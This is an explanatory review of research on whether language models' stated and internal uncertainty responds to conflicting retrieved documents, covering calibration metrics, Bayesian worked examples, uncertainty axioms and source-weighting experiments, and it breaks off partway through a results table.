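# How well AI systems' stated uncertainty tracks conflicting evidence

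## What does it mean for stated uncertainty to track conflicting evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and that can answer questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. What a model learned in training has gaps and goes out of date, so developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Its weakness is that the documents may disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

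A model's stated uncertainty tracks conflicting evidence if the doubt it expresses rises when its documents disagree and stays low when they do not. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gives a health example in which someone asks whether vaping is harmful and the search returns two web pages. One says that vape pens may raise the risk of serious illness, notably "popcorn lung", while the other says that vaping "is not something harmful at all".

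A model could express doubt about this in at least four ways. It could give its confidence as a number ("I am 70% confident that vaping is harmful") or as a level such as "high" or "low", which researchers call stated or verbalised confidence. It could hedge, using a word or phrase that weakens the claim ("Vaping may be harmful"). It could report the disagreement ("One page links vaping to lung disease and another denies any harm"). Or it could explain its doubt ("Probably yes, but I am unsure because the second page denies the harm that the first describes").

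These four forms convey different things. Numbers are easy to compare but give no reason for the uncertainty. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) object to both numbers and hedges because neither shows which pieces of evidence conflict, so the reader has no way to resolve the conflict. A report of the disagreement describes only the documents, and a model can report that its sources differ and then state with full confidence that the first is right. An explanation also makes a claim about what happened inside the model, such as that the second page lowered its confidence, and that claim may be false however sensible it sounds. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually influenced the model.

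### From the evidence to the answer

The model's internal uncertainty is an intermediate step between the conflict in the two web pages and the uncertainty stated to the user. Before a model produces words, it computes a probability for every possible continuation of the text. If it gives "yes" 52% and "no" 48% at the point where it must answer, it is internally uncertain, regardless of what it then writes. Researchers can also estimate internal uncertainty by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers vary, or by examining the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

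Either link can fail while the other holds. A model's probability for its answer may fall from 95% to 55% when it reads the second page, but it may still write an unqualified "Yes, vaping is harmful", leaving the user unaware of the conflict. Or the probability may stay at 95%, in which case the confident answer accurately reports the model's confidence, but that confidence doesn't reflect the second page. Training might also teach a model to write "sources differ" whenever it reads two documents with opposite conclusions, without changing the probabilities behind its answer. Researchers who examined only the text would count this as success.

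Most studies test either the step from evidence to a model's internal uncertainty or the step from internal to stated uncertainty, and a result about one is not evidence about the other. Han and colleagues test the first step by measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without asking the models how sure they are. Sun and colleagues test the second by checking whether a model's written explanation mentions the words that shift its internal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compare the finished answer with the documents and do not measure internal uncertainty.

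### Kinds of conflict

The documents that a model receives with a question or claim form its evidence set. Liu and colleagues set aside the irrelevant documents and sort the rest into those that support a claim and those that contradict it. The evidence conflicts if there is at least one document in each group, so whether it conflicts can depend on how the claim is worded. Their example is the query "Should we all get vaccinated?", which Perplexity, an AI search engine, received in September 2025. The engine retrieved reliable documents with differing views and replied that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Some of the documents supported that reply and others contradicted it. All of the documents support an answer that recommends vaccination in general but mentions exceptions, such as severe allergies, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even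 if it supports only part of it.

Documents can disagree for different reasons. One is factual contradiction. For example, one passage dates the founding of the University of Warsaw to 1816 and another gives a different year, so at most one of them can be right. Another reason is that the question is ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, uses the example of a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. Two documents could list different colleges and both be correct. Documents can also differ because they were written at different times, as with passages that report different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin. Liu and colleagues classify this case as ambiguity because the question names no year, and the boundary between the two categories is not sharp. Finally, documents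 can express different opinions. Competent people disagree about whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and more documents may not settle the question.

In all these cases the documents disagree with one another, but in a context-memory conflict a document disagrees with what the model learned in training. To take an example from the Model Spec about the population of Paraguay, a model may have learned the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 and then find an estimate for January 2025 of about 6,972,807. Such a conflict needs only one document and can't be seen in the input, so a researcher has to find out separately what the model would have answered without the document.

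Conflicting evidence can justify different kinds of doubt. If a model has one page about Rochester, New York, and another about Rochester, Minnesota, it has reason to be unsure which city the user meant, but this doesn't give it reason to doubt the information on either page.

To study how a model handles conflicting evidence, researchers need to know where the conflict is, and one way to ensure this is to create it themselves. ContraQA, a dataset that Liu and colleagues draw on, contains genuine documents altered to contradict the originals. Another dataset, MacNoise, includes false passages, such as one saying that Joe Biden wrote *Dreams From My Father*, beside others that correctly name Barack Obama. But a model may have learned in training who wrote the book, in which case the false passage also creates a context-memory conflict. If the model stays confident, it may be relying on that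 correct knowledge rather than overlooking the disagreement between passages.

The other method is to collect documents as they occur and ask people to label which side each one takes. This makes the conflicts more natural but the labels less certain. Liu and colleagues used a language model to label documents and examined by hand 50 cases in which its label differed from the dataset's. In 28 of these, the dataset was wrong because its answer was out of date or the human annotation was incorrect. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. One page reports research suggesting that cats can read human emotions but ends by denying that they can read minds. The dataset labels this page as supporting the claim that cats understand human emotions, while the model labelled it as contradicting the claim. Because the 50 cases were all disagreements, they do not give the dataset's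 overall error rate, but they do show that some apparent failures to notice a conflict are labelling errors.

### Measuring uncertainty

Predictive entropy is a common measure of internal uncertainty. It expresses how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Sun and colleagues apply entropy to fact-checking, where a model decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is neutral. A model that gives these verdicts probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of about 0.39. One that gives them 45%, 45% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.95, close to the three-option maximum of ln 3 (about 1.10). Calculating entropy takes only one run of the model but requires access to its raw scores for each answer.

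Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is but not where it comes from. A model might give 45% to "supports" and 45% to "refutes" when two strong documents conflict, or 45% to "supports" and 45% to "neutral" when its only document is vague. The entropy is the same in both cases, even though the labels differ. In a yes-or-no task, the probabilities can match too, since a model may give 50% both when it has two good opposing documents and when it has no information.

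Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To compute the error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence (Han and colleagues use ten of equal width) and take a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

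Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 51 right, and another 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 right. Its accuracy is 85% in the first bin, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. In the second bin, its accuracy is 65% and the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE), for which 0 is a perfect score, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves aside the size of the figures and looks at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

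AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 60% against 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

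### Why good calibration is not enough

Neither ECE nor AUROC accounts for conflicting evidence, so a model can do well on ECE while ignoring every conflict. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, half with documents that agree and half with documents that disagree, and get 90% of the first half right and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. If it reports 75% confidence every time, its ECE is 0. Yet it is 15 points underconfident where the documents agree and 15 points overconfident where they conflict, and a user who reads "75%" can't tell which case applies. The table compares this model with two others that have the same accuracy.

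| Stated confidence when documents agree | Stated confidence when they conflict | ECE | AUROC | Does confidence fall with conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 99% | 90% | 0.195 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |

The model in the middle row tracks conflict but is badly overconfident. The AUROC column does show when a model always states the same confidence, but a good AUROC doesn't prove that a model tracks conflict either. A model that states higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones will score well, whether or not the documents affected its confidence.

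Testing whether stated uncertainty tracks conflicting evidence requires varying the conflict and measuring how the stated uncertainty changes. Suppose a model hedges in 80 of 100 answers based on conflicting documents and in 78 of 100 answers based on documents that agree. The two-point difference is the relevant measure of tracking, since the 80 by itself mostly reflects a cautious style.

The comparison must also be fair. A question about infinite scrolling invites hedging even without documents, while one about the founding of a university does not. If most conflicting cases use the first kind of question and most agreeing cases use the second, the questions alone may explain the extra hedging on the conflicts. A matched control avoids this problem by changing the documents while keeping the question the same or nearly the same. Han and colleagues do this with HealthContradict, a set of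 920 yes-or-no health questions, which they give models with one page and with two opposing pages. The match is still imperfect because the conflicting version is longer and has an extra document. Two agreeing pages would be a stricter control than one.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published norms for how their models should express uncertainty. These norms are aims, not findings. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a definition of how the company wants its models to behave.

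In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that, as a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit when the uncertainty is greater and the consequences of an error are worse. OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including limited knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests and questions about the future. It does not list disagreement between sources, although it does suggest the phrase "If my sources are correct". By default, the model should express uncertainty in conversational language and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. A study that asks for a percentage therefore measures something most users would not see from a model that follows this default.

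OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one, so a model cannot do well by hedging on everything. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

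Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude, comes closer to the chain described above. Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and to convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. These requirements cover, in turn, the step from evidence to internal uncertainty and the step from internal uncertainty to words. Anthropic also warns against needless caveats, and it treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty that it calls "epistemic cowardice". A model would fall short of this standard if it had good grounds to believe the first page on vaping but replied only that opinions vary, to avoid an argument.

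## How should confidence change when sources disagree?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a precise answer. It is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

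Suppose a claim has 1 to 1 odds of being true, and a source that is right 80% of the time supports it. The source would support the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Another source of the same quality would multiply the odds by 4 again if it agreed, or divide them by 4 if it disagreed.

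| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One 80% source in favour | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two 80% sources in favour | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| One 80% source in favour, one 80% source against | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One 90% source in favour, one 60% source against | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |

Confidence should be lower when sources conflict than when they agree, but how much lower depends on how reliable the sources are. With two 80% reliable sources, the probability that a given source is right is 0.94 if they agree and 0.50 if they disagree. With a 90% source and a 60% source, the probability that the more reliable one is right only drops from 0.93 to 0.86. A model that reported 50% confidence in every conflict would be underconfident in the second case, even though it had detected the disagreement.

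Two sources that each justify a confidence of 0.80 alone can together justify 0.94, whereas averaging would give 0.80. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) study rules for revising one's degree of belief after learning other people's. They call this effect synergy and argue that a rule is worse without it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) defends one such rule by arguing that, for opinions about objective chances, it effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

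The figures in the table assume that the sources are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If the second page copies the first, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.80. If it copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, it would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 0.86. Disagreement still lowers the probability as much as it would if the sources were independent, because a page that contradicts another can't have copied the claim from it. Copying also weakens the evidence from a majority. When two 80% sources support a claim and a third contradicts it, the probability is 0.80 if all three are independent, but 0.50 if one of the two copied the other.

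The starting probability also matters. When two equally reliable sources disagree, they cancel out, and the probability returns to its starting value. If the probability of a claim was 0.90 before anyone read the two sources, it should still be 0.90 afterwards.

### Balanced evidence is not the same as no evidence

The table gives 0.50 both for no evidence and for two equal sources that disagree. The number shows how the evidence balances but not how much of it there is.

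A beta distribution can distinguish having no evidence from having evenly split evidence. It shows how likely each possible value of an unknown proportion is, such as the share of all documents on a topic that support a claim. Before anyone reads a document, Beta(1,1) treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each supporting document adds 1 to the first number and each opposing document adds 1 to the second, so ten of each, drawn at random, give Beta(11,11). The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation, which measures spread, falls from 0.29 to 0.10. After twenty documents, the share very probably lies between 0.30 and 0.70.

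A new supporting document raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.67 if it is the first, but only to 0.52 if there were already twenty documents, evenly split.

If every source on a yes-or-no claim is known to be right 80% of the time, ten sources for the claim and ten against cancel out. One more source in favor then moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, just as it would with no earlier evidence. But a ten-to-ten split should cast doubt on the 80% figure, because twenty independent sources of that quality would split evenly only about once in 500 times. More likely, the sources are less reliable than they seemed or the question is ambiguous.

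Someone with no evidence should look for some, while someone with twenty documents that split evenly should find out why they disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that treats missing knowledge and conflict between sources as separate kinds of uncertainty. A single confidence figure merges the two, but evidential learning, a family of training methods, has a model output both the amount of evidence and how that evidence divides between answers.

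### Five axioms for a model that reads a document

Bayes' rule requires reliability figures that a model's developers rarely have. A less demanding standard specifies only which way uncertainty should move. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) propose five axioms of this kind in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. Each compares the uncertainty of a model's answer with and without a document.

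The main example is a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford. If a model answers "Old Trafford" both before and after reading a page that confirms it, its uncertainty should fall. If it answers "Wembley Stadium" both times although the page contradicts this, its uncertainty should rise. The table lists all five axioms, with average results for one measure of uncertainty on one dataset.

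| Axiom | Model's answer | Document | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| 3 | Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

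The figures are for Llama2-chat 7B, a small model from 2023, on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The measure is semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated answers to the same question, grouped by meaning.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures of uncertainty on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. Four use the probabilities of the sampled answers: predictive entropy, semantic entropy, and a version of each that gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning. The other three use only the text of the answers and measure how similar the answers are to one another. The questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA (trivia from the web) and NQ-open (real Google queries), with about 3,000 from each. The researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the results concern only internal uncertainty.

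No measure satisfied all five axioms. Axioms 1 and 3 generally held and Axioms 2 and 4 largely failed, because uncertainty tended to fall whether the document supported the answer or contradicted it. This makes the successes less impressive, since a measure that falls whenever the model receives a document will satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 whatever the document says. Even irrelevant documents lowered Llama2's average predictive entropy on PopQA from 1.29 to 1.11, although they raised it on TriviaQA from 1.14 to 1.42.

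The failures on Axiom 5 are harder to interpret. For Llama2, only the two meaning-weighted measures passed, and only on some datasets. One recorded failure was a rise in predictive entropy from 0.897 to 0.909, a statistically significant increase of only about 1%. With so many questions, a significance test can detect changes too small to matter.

The test of Axiom 2 also has a weakness. In the main version, Soudani and colleagues did not check whether the document contradicted the answer. They assumed the document was correct and counted every case in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. But a search engine may have returned a page that never mentioned the answer, leaving no conflict to detect. To address this, they supplied a document chosen for its relevance, and average uncertainty on PopQA still fell under all seven measures, though not significantly. They also repeated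 the test with a separate program that judged whether the document contradicted the answer, and Axioms 2 and 4 failed again.

Evidence from newer models covers only cases where the documents support the answer. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examines questions that Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents significantly raised the models' confidence in seven of twelve tests, including every test on TriviaQA but none on Natural Questions, the collection from which NQ-open derives. So Axiom 1 doesn't always hold, even for these larger models.

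### An attempted repair

Soudani and colleagues tried to correct the measures by multiplying each uncertainty score by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answers. Their most successful version used MiniCheck, a program that scores from 0 to 1 how well a document supports a statement:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05R₁ − 0.90R₂) × original uncertainty

Here E is how closely the model's answers with and without the document agree, R₁ is how well the document supports the answer given without it, and R₂ is how well the document supports the answer given with it. If the model keeps its answer, the factor multiplies the uncertainty by 0.20 when the document fully supports that answer and by 1.15 when the document gives it no support.

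This correction made uncertainty a better guide to accuracy. With semantic entropy and Llama2, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA, from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-open and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. The correction helped much less with contradicted answers, where the share of cases that satisfied Axiom 2 rose from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA, stayed at 32% on PopQA and fell slightly on NQ-open. This is probably because the correction is too small to reverse the error. In the PopQA results above, semantic entropy fell from 4.10 to 3.38 when it should have risen, and multiplying 3.38 by 1.15 gives 3.89, which is still below 4.10. The correction works mainly by lowering uncertainty about supported answers, so the better AUROC is not evidence that the measure now responds properly to conflict.

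The method also assumes that the system retrieves documents only once. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) points out that earlier uncertainty measures for RAG suit only systems that retrieve once and insert the documents into the prompt, while newer systems may search several times as they reason.

### What if the document is wrong?

The axioms assume that the supplied material is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question. They therefore exclude disagreements between documents and cover only conflicts between a correct document and the model's own memory.

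If the document is wrong, Axiom 3 can contradict the principle from which Soudani and colleagues derive it, that a false answer should carry more uncertainty than a true one. Suppose a model correctly answers "Old Trafford", reads a page that wrongly names Wembley Stadium, and changes its answer. Because the page contradicts the old answer and supports the new one, the axiom requires the model to be less uncertain about Wembley than it was about Old Trafford.

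Most real documents are neither perfectly reliable nor worthless. For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule implies that Axioms 1 and 2 hold for any independent source that is right more than half the time, though the change in confidence may be tiny. If a model is 95% confident and a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts it, the model's confidence should fall to 83%. If the source is right only 55% of the time, confidence should fall only to 94%. A source that is right exactly half the time should have no effect.

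Axiom 3 can fail even for a fairly good source. Suppose a model is 75% confident in one answer, and a source that is right 80% of the time supports the other. The odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the original answer and are now 4 to 3 against it. The model should change its answer but be only 57% confident in the new one, whereas Axiom 3 would require more than 75%. Someone who changes their mind because of one fallible source often has reason to be less sure than before.

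A score for how much a document changes a model's answer cannot show whether the document is reliable. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measures how far a model's predictions with and without the supplied context diverge. It finds that the divergence does not indicate which prediction is wrong, so it argues for using a prior. Measures of written answers have a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats an authoritative reference and a conspiracy website as equally good evidence.

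### Do models give more weight to better sources?

A model could satisfy Bayes' rule without calculating odds, as long as reliable and independent sources influenced it more than others. Several experiments test this by checking which source a model follows when sources disagree. They measure how the evidence affects the model's answer, not its stated confidence, but a model that weighs its sources wrongly will have the wrong level of confidence to report.

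An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that signs of quality had little effect on which answer models chose. The researchers collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that argued for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all now old.

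Paragraphs that closely resembled the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. To test whether relevance caused this, Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence that said the paragraph was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or a negative one. The opening sentence added no evidence, though it is reasonable to prefer relevant paragraphs, since an irrelevant one supports neither side. The study could not test whether models trust reputable publishers, because the paragraphs came without web addresses or dates.

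*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how source labels affect a model's choice between conflicting facts, using 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers took fictional people, buildings and other subjects from an existing dataset, NeoQA, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Each model saw two tables that differed in one altered fact, such as a person's nationality, and chose between the two values. The researchers then labelled the tables with invented sources and measured how far the models' probabilities for each value moved. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. This order of reliability is plausible, although the researchers stress that no ranking is right in every context.

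The models did much worse on independence. Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different accounts | 34 percentage points |
| Twice, from the same account | 30 percentage points |
| Once, with two different accounts named as sources | 6 percentage points |

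Under Bayes' rule, if a government source is right 90% of the time and each account contradicting it is right 60% of the time, a second independent account should lower the probability of the government's version from 0.86 to 0.80. Repeating the same account should not lower it at all. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional source. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the repetition effect by up to 79%, but only in this artificial setting.

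Few of the models treated an unresolvable conflict as a reason not to answer. When the tables had no sources and the options included "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave that option an average probability below 10%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, and its average fell from 59% to 46% when the tables had sources.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most models respond to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But it also finds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim.

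### Impossible statistics in a workplace discussion

A label such as "government" is only an indirect sign of quality. A stricter test is whether a model examines the evidence itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party each estimated the same quantity, then asked each model for a single estimate. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

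Only the analyst's message varied in detail. The simplest version gave a 75% retention estimate from a model of customer losses. A more detailed version added that the data covered 2,400 accounts over 18 months and gave a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%. A third version changed only the interval, to 74.97–75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for 2,400 accounts.

The Source Preference Index (SPI) measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

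SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others give 45%, 48% and 45%, their average is 46%. A model that answers 46% has an SPI of 0, one that answers 75% has an SPI of 1, and one that answers 66% has an SPI of about 0.69. A careful analyst may deserve more weight than three people with rough impressions, so no particular SPI is correct. The important result is how the SPI changes with the quality of the analyst's evidence.

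When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a valid method and valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.45 on average over the bare claim. That response is reasonable. But impossible statistics worked almost as well:

| Model | SPI with valid statistics | SPI with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
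| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Impossible statistics should add no influence beyond that of the method description, and arguably should count against the analyst. On average, they added about 74% as much influence as valid statistics.

Lack of ability explains only part of this. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time, but none identified the flaw in the advertising example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid message. Within the thread, Opus 4.5 questioned the retention interval in only 15% of its written reasoning, and in 65% of those cases it still endorsed the analyst.

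These models responded strongly to a description of methods, whereas those that Wan and colleagues tested largely ignored references and tone. These models are newer, but the test materials also differ, so it isn't clear that the models have changed. In both studies, a change in wording could move the answer without improving the evidence. Other signs of reliability had almost no effect in the workplace thread. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the SPI by 0.02 on average, and mentioning the senior colleague's position changed it by less than 0.001. However, some disclosures were easy to miss, such as the remark "They came in on the B", which meant that the source had invested in the company.

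Telling the models to check the statistics helped only some of them. Pradhan and Goley wrote a checklist that named the kinds of flaw in the experiment, which no ordinary user could do. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because every model that began to rely less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for GPT-5.4, whose SPI fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, and for Opus 4.5, whose SPI fell by 0.39 and 0.18. Sonnet 4.5 was less selective, with drops of 0.45 and 0.30, and the other three models barely changed or relied more on the impossible statistics. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which compares models' handling of copied reports with exact Bayesian answers, similarly finds that an instruction can have the side effect of weakening the influence of evidence that is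 not a copy.

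## Does the probability a model gives its answer fall when contrary evidence is added?

If a model has read a page that links vaping to lung disease and then receives another that denies any harm, the probability it gives its answer should fall. Experiments on this question measure the model's internal uncertainty, not what it would tell a user. In the most direct test, adding a wrong document to a correct one lowered the probability, but by much less than it lowered accuracy. Adding a correct document to a wrong one often raised the probability.

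### An early test with a hundred passages

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) studied question-answering systems from before ChatGPT. Their main system, Fusion-in-Decoder, read 100 Wikipedia passages per question. They took questions that it answered correctly and replaced the answer in some passages with a random answer of the same type. For instance, a passage about the Buffalo Bills winning their division in 1995 might give the year as 1936. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer for questions from NQ-open, and about 22 for questions from TriviaQA.

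Chen and colleagues then compared the system's confidence before and after the change, using the probability it gave to the words of the answer. The table shows how often confidence fell.

| Share of answer-bearing passages altered | Confidence fell, NQ-open | Confidence fell, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 52% | 74% |

If confidence tracked conflict, it would fall most often when the passages were evenly split and less often once they all gave the same new answer. On NQ-open, it fell in about half of cases however the passages were split. On TriviaQA, it fell in more than half of cases, but just as often when all the passages had been changed as when three quarters had. The falls may therefore have come from the odd replacements, or from a clash with what the system had learned, rather than from disagreement between passages.

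These figures probably measure the system's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Chen and colleagues describe them as confidence in the correct answer, but the system stopped giving that answer 98% of the time when every passage had changed, so the correct answer's probability should have fallen in nearly every case.

One reason for the weak response is that the system relied on only a few passages. Altering a random quarter of the answer-bearing passages changed its answer in 8% of cases, whereas altering the quarter ranked most relevant changed it in about 30%. On NQ-open, the system kept its original answer 69% of the time even when the researchers altered all but the three most influential passages. It may therefore never detect a conflict between those three and the other fourteen.

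### A calibrator that learned to refrain

Chen and colleagues next trained a calibrator, a separate program that decides whether the system should answer. Its inputs were the system's confidence and an average of its internal representation of the text. Each test used the same question twice, once with unaltered passages and once with conflicting ones. The calibrator was supposed to let the system answer in the first case and stop it in the second.

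The researchers used three kinds of conflict. In the first, they applied the random replacement described above to half of the passages that contained the answer. In the second, they used ambiguous questions and retrieved genuine passages for each interpretation. In the third, they used facts that had changed, with passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia.

| Conflicts in the calibrator's training | Accuracy on random replacements | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy on changed facts |
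|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Random replacements | 99% | 14% | 29% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Changed facts | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| All three | 98% | 54% | 73% |

The calibrators did well on the kind of conflict they had trained on and usually badly on the others, probably because they had learned to recognize a particular kind of altered evidence. A random replacement leaves an out-of-place name or date in a passage, but that clue is missing when two genuine passages answer different readings of a question. The calibrator trained on about 10,000 realistic conflicts from ambiguous questions also transferred better than the one trained on about 72,000 artificial conflicts made by random replacement.

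The lowest scores are puzzling because a calibrator that always refused would be right half the time. They would make sense if a pair counted as correct only when the calibrator got both halves right, but Chen and colleagues call the measure binary accuracy. The scores for changed facts also come from only about 55 pairs.

### Health questions with opposing pages

Han and colleagues tested newer models on the health questions from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026), which pairs each question with opposing web pages. In each pair, the page that agrees with the scientific evidence counts as correct. The pages are ordinary web text, averaging 2,347 words. The 920 cases use only 81 different questions, each with one or more pairs of pages. A model that always answered "no" would be correct in 73.5% of cases.

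Han and colleagues asked each model every question under five conditions: with no page, the correct page, the wrong page, and both pages in each order. They used six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B (a version of Llama adapted to medicine), Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Whenever the researchers included a page, they told the model to answer only YES or NO, based on the context provided.

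A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The researchers took the logits for YES and NO and converted them to probabilities:

p(YES) = exp(logit of YES) ÷ (exp(logit of YES) + exp(logit of NO))

Confidence is the larger of p(YES) and p(NO). It depends only on the margin, which is the gap between the two logits. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8%. Above 6, the margin can fall a long way with almost no effect on confidence.

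The table shows averages over the six models. The last column, derived from the changes Han and colleagues report, compares the models' confidence with their confidence when they had only the correct page.

| Pages supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Confidence relative to correct page only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 | – |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 | – |
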